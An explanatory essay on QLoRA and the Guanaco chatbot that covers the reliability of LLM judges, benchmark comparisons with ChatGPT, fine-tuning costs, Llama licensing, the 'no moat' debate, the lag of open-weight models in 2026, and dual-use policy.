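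Researchers still report similar problems with newer judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. Both are small, inexpensive models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did better in a revised version of *With a Grain of SALT* (2024). Its verdicts in the two answer orders agreed with a kappa of 0.70 to 0.80.

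A judge can be consistent and still pick the wrong answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong. A GPT-4o judge with a widely used prompt scored 56.6%, a little better than guessing. LLM judging has nevertheless become a practical standard, and *FairJudge* (2026) cites surveys that list robustness and generalization among the open challenges for LLM judges.

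### Chat quality and knowledge

A chatbot can give attractive answers without knowing more than its base model. Guanaco 65B scored 62.2 on MMLU, slightly below untuned LLaMA's 63.4. The team also tuned a 65B model on FLAN v2, a large collection of conventional language tasks. That model beat both on MMLU but scored only 48.4% on the Vicuna benchmark. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other, and that results depend on how closely the tuning data resembles the test.

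Mathematics was Guanaco's biggest weakness. When the team asked it to factorize 1833, it answered that the number is prime and then gave the factors 2 × 3² × 17, which multiply to 306. The researchers pointed out both mistakes but wrongly gave the factorization as 3 × 17 × 43, which is 2193. The correct answer is 3 × 13 × 47. Their error appears in both the preprint and the conference version.

LLM judges also miss wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Giving it a reference solution cut this to 3. GPT-4 made some of its mistakes on problems it could solve when asked separately.

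Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this gap between appearance and accuracy in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

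On standard tests, however, more imitation data left scores for knowledge, coding and math flat or made them worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, LLaMA 13B fell from 20% to 15% after training on the broad mixture of imitation data, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on synthetic questions of the same kind raised the 13B model to 27%, so imitation did work for a narrow task. Larger base models did substantially better.

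The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expertise or much time rewarded fluent, confident answers and missed factual errors. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

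Only part of this criticism applies to Guanaco. Gudibande and colleagues did not test it, and its developers did not distill it from ChatGPT. Its largest version was five times the size of the biggest model they tested. But their warning about raters is about how people judge answers, so it applies whatever a model was trained on. It fits the QLoRA results well, since Guanaco's human ratings were high while its MMLU score hardly changed. Guanaco also learned to imitate replies that OASST1's volunteers had chosen, so it may have learned what people find appealing without becoming more accurate.

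### What later tests found

In June 2023, the Vicuna developers introduced a harder test called MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, across eight areas including math, coding and reasoning. GPT-4 scores each answer on its own out of ten. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists the scores alongside MMLU results and Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. AlpacaEval, another automated test, uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

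| | ChatGPT | Guanaco 65B | Guanaco 33B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.94 | 6.41 | 6.53 | 6.39 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo, June 2023 | 1130 | not rated | 1065 | 1061 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 86.1% | 71.8% | not listed | 70.4% |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 62.1 | 57.6 | 52.1 |

Guanaco 65B's MT-Bench score is 81% of ChatGPT's. The 99.3% came from a different format, in which GPT-4 saw the two answers side by side, but the difference between the two percentages is too large for the format alone to explain. The follow-up questions explain some of it. Guanaco 33B's score fell from 6.88 on the first turn to 6.18 on the second, while ChatGPT's fell from 8.08 to 7.81. But Guanaco 33B reached only 85% of ChatGPT's score on the first turn, so most of the gap was there before any follow-up.

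The MT-Bench scores also give reason to doubt the corrected figure for Open Assistant. LMSYS scored an Open Assistant model based on LLaMA 30B (also called 33B) at 6.41, close to Guanaco 33B's 6.53. The QLoRA team had put the two almost 20 percentage points apart. Open Assistant released more than one model of that size, so the two groups may have tested different versions.

AlpacaEval's standard errors are 1.2 points for ChatGPT and 1.6 for Guanaco, so the 14-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the win rates combine as they do in the Elo system, Guanaco 65B would beat ChatGPT about 29% of the time. Tatsu Lab warns in its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that GPT-4 may favor longer answers and models tuned on GPT-4's own output, though the second bias should not have helped Guanaco.

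Chatbot Arena is the best check on the automated scores because people there vote on answers to their own questions. Guanaco 33B's Arena rating implies a 41% win rate against ChatGPT, compared with an expected 63% in the QLoRA team's own human comparison. In a September 2023 copy of the Arena table, Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20230905* (2023), Guanaco 33B is rated 1036, ten points below Vicuna 13B. Guanaco 65B, the model for which the 99.3% claim was made, still had no Arena rating.

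## What did cheap fine-tuning change for open-weight models?

QLoRA made it much cheaper to adapt an existing large language model, but not to create a new one. The University of Washington team could turn LLaMA 65B into a chatbot in a day because Meta had already trained LLaMA and released its weights to researchers. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, mostly because companies paid to train new base models.

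### What became cheap

In the slides for their NeurIPS talk, Dettmers and colleagues wrote that QLoRA makes fine-tuning "18x cheaper". The figure describes equipment and not a price. By their count, full fine-tuning of a 70B model takes 840 GB of GPU memory, or 36 consumer cards, and QLoRA takes 46 GB, or two cards:

840 ÷ 46 ≈ 18

36 ÷ 2 = 18

According to the slides, ordinary LoRA needs 154 GB of memory, so LoRA cuts memory use by a factor of about 5.5 and 4-bit storage cuts it by a further 3.3. The cost of renting GPUs would fall by much less than a factor of 18, because two GPUs do far less arithmetic per hour than 36 and would have to run for longer.

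For a small team, the minimum hardware needed for fine-tuning can matter more than the cost of renting it. Dettmers and colleagues describe QLoRA as the first method that can fine-tune a 33B model on a single consumer GPU, and call it "an equalizing factor" between large corporations and small teams. They also estimated that an iPhone could fine-tune a 7B model on 3 million tokens a night while charging, so people could train on private data without giving it to a company. At that rate, Guanaco 7B's training run would take about five nights.

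Pretraining is on another scale. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, report that Meta trained the 65B model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 1,022,362 hours of GPU time. Guanaco 65B's run covered at most 15.4 million tokens in 24 GPU-hours:

tokens: 1.4 trillion ÷ 15.4 million ≈ 91,000

GPU-hours: 1,022,362 ÷ 24 ≈ 43,000

The second ratio is rough because Meta used 80 GB A100 cards and the Washington team used a 48 GB card. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, Guanaco's final run would cost $48 and LLaMA's about $2 million.

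Neither total includes the many other models the Washington team trained or Meta's earlier experiments. Meta estimated that developing the LLaMA family used 2,638 MWh of electricity, compared with 777 MWh for the final training runs of its four models. GPU-hours also leave out the work of the volunteers who wrote OASST1, which the Washington team got for free.

### Meta's weights, on Meta's terms

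In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the first LLaMA under a noncommercial research licence and promised to grant access case by case. The weights leaked about a week later, but the terms did not change. The Washington team's repository limits Guanaco to purposes "in line with the LLaMA license", so the licence did not allow businesses to build a product on it. In the same repository, Dettmers and colleagues thank Meta for releasing LLaMA and say their work would not have been possible without it.

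Meta loosened its terms with Llama 2 on July 18, 2023. The *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* gives users a royalty-free right to run, modify and redistribute the model, with no general ban on commercial use. Developers own the changes they make. A small firm could now apply Guanaco's training method to Llama 2 and sell the result. The Washington team added a Llama 2 example to its code on July 19.

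Llama 2's license still had restrictions. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission to use it, which Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals. That rule affected very few companies. The license also banned using Llama 2 or its output to improve other language models, which probably mattered more to researchers because it ruled out Alpaca-style distillation into any model outside the Llama 2 family. Users also had to follow Meta's acceptable use policy.

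### The "no moat" argument

In early April 2023, a senior Google engineer circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense of a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo for the research firm SemiAnalysis on May 4, 19 days before the QLoRA preprint, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They added that they disagreed with it.

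Sernau based his argument on LoRA. An adapter for a popular model size cost about $100 and took less than a day to train, so almost anyone with an idea could try it. Improvements could also accumulate, as one developer added instruction following and others added dialogue or tool use. Each adapter makes only a low-rank change to the weights, but the sum of many such changes need not be low-rank. A company that retrained a giant model from scratch would lose these accumulated improvements.

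Sernau concluded that small models that developers could improve quickly would overtake large ones. He wrote in the memo that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

QLoRA seemed to strengthen this case. Sernau had been thinking of models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and QLoRA extended cheap fine-tuning to 65 billion. He also expected small, carefully chosen datasets to do better than large ones, and for chat, Dettmers and colleagues did get a better model from fewer than 10,000 OASST1 conversations than from 450,000 FLAN v2 examples.

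The weak part of Sernau's memo was its claim that open models had caught up. He relied on GPT-4's grading of Vicuna, a method he called "suspect", and on surveys of which chatbot's answers people preferred. Guanaco's 99.3% also came from grading by GPT-4.

Gudibande and colleagues took the opposing view that month, arguing that imitating ChatGPT mostly changes a model's style, so open developers should work on better base models instead.

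The QLoRA results give each side some support. Knowledge, as measured by MMLU, depended mostly on the base model. Untuned LLaMA 65B scores 28 points higher than untuned 7B, while the tuned 65B model's score ranged only from 56.7 to 63.9 across the team's eight tuning datasets. The judge's ratings on the Vicuna benchmark depended mostly on the tuning data. Guanaco 7B reached 87.0% of ChatGPT's score there, while a 65B model tuned on Alpaca's data reached 70.7%.

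Fine-tuning can also improve a model's abilities, so "mostly style" is too strong as a general rule. Touvron and colleagues raised LLaMA 65B's MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9 with a brief round of instruction tuning. Later reasoning models are a much stronger example. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made R1 by training its V3 base model further, largely with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates V3 at 133 on its general index of capabilities and the May 2025 version of R1 at 142.

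That further training was not cheap in the sense that Sernau meant. Epoch AI's estimates of total training compute are 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, a difference of about 7 × 10²³. A standard approximation for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, which for LLaMA 65B gives:

6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

If the estimates are about right, DeepSeek used more compute to turn V3 into R1 than Meta used to train LLaMA 65B.

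### How the predictions turned out

Three years after publishing the memo, SemiAnalysis returned to the question in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which combined four tests of math, coding and knowledge into one score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model that Guanaco had supposedly matched, scored 75.7, while Llama 2 70B, a newer and larger base model than Guanaco's, scored 39.9. Open models closed that gap only in July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.

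Meta did this by pretraining a model six times the size of LLaMA 65B rather than by combining many small adapters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B is much nearer in size to LLaMA 65B and came close to the stronger GPT-4o, but Alibaba pretrained it on 18 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as Meta used for LLaMA 65B. On this point the evidence clearly supports Gudibande and colleagues.

Sernau was also wrong about what customers would pay for. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, whose best models are closed, has increased its annualized revenue by more than $65 billion since May 2025. He called Meta the "one clear winner" in the memo because everyone was building on its architecture, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API (access to a model on its owner's servers).

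Sernau was closer to the truth about secrecy when he predicted in the memo that outsiders would keep working out what the large labs were doing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the period since 2022 into three eras and find that the time open models took to match the first closed model of each era roughly halved from one era to the next. In the current era of AI agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Open models are also in demand. Fireworks, a company that hosts them, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

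### How far behind are open models in 2026?

Most recent estimates put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones between three and seven months. For the best open model on each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted back to the day a public closed model first reached the same score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, estimated the lag on cyber tasks.

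| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General capability | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 4 to 7 months |
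| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers depend on the method. Epoch AI's average rises from four months to six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in early November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Open models probably lag behind closed ones by more than most of the estimates imply. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize harder for public ones. It also warns that closed labs do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

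Models are improving so quickly that a few months can also make a large difference in capability. Epoch AI compares the average gap in its scores, 8 points, to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

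Companies pay for nearly all of the leading open models. They include the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as Amazon, which now has the strongest American open model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, more than ten times the figure for LLaMA 65B. A team building something like Guanaco today would start from a far better model, but it would still depend on a company choosing to release that model's weights.

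### Dual use and the rules

Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuning is "a dual-use technology that can be abused to cause harm". They argued that wide access would still do more good than harm, because outsiders could analyze models independently. They saw the alternative as leaving language models to large corporations that release neither weights nor code for auditing.

The research on Guanaco's own methods is decent evidence that open weights help outsiders audit models. Yoshida's check of NF4 and Biderman and colleagues' tests of adapters both depended on weights that anyone could download. But access to weights allows only part of an audit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

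Critics of open release point out that developers cannot control what others do with the weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), a report on AISI's results, noted that users can remove an open model's safety guardrails. This was hardly an issue for Guanaco, since the LLaMA base models had no safety training to remove. Guanaco's developers warned that it was for research and "could produce problematic outputs". The removal of guardrails matters more for today's open models, which are much more capable.

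Sernau thought that one company's restrictions achieved little, because anyone with bad intentions could pick another model. That argument is weaker when the best open models trail the best closed ones. A lab that keeps a new capability closed can then delay its spread by some months, which gives defenders time to fix weaknesses.

The two sides disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the article, called this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. One successful defense does not show that open models help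 defenders more overall, and the answer may well differ between a software company and a hospital.

Governments have mostly monitored open-weight models rather than restricting them. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, advised monitoring the models for risks and found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that point. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House now has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web.

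Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include an indicative threshold for when someone who modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes a provider too. The modification has to use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Guanaco 65B would fall far below that threshold. If each token took about the same amount of arithmetic in both runs, training Guanaco took about 1/91,000 of the compute used to train LLaMA 65B. The team would have needed about 30,000 times as much to count as a provider. The threshold spares small teams obligations they could not meet, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed, since one day of training turned LLaMA from a text predictor into a chatbot.

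That leaves much of the responsibility with whoever releases the base model, and developers can test it for misuse before releasing it. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a determined user could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They reported that the tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The result supported the release, but it depends on how well the researchers tuned the model, and later methods may make it more dangerous.

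### Training outside the large labs

Small groups now adapt or build models for uses that large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on their phones. Models like these can be small, so their makers do not need the best base model.

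A few public projects have also pretrained models. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Researchers there can fine-tune the model, as the Washington team did with LLaMA, and can also inspect the data used to train the base model.
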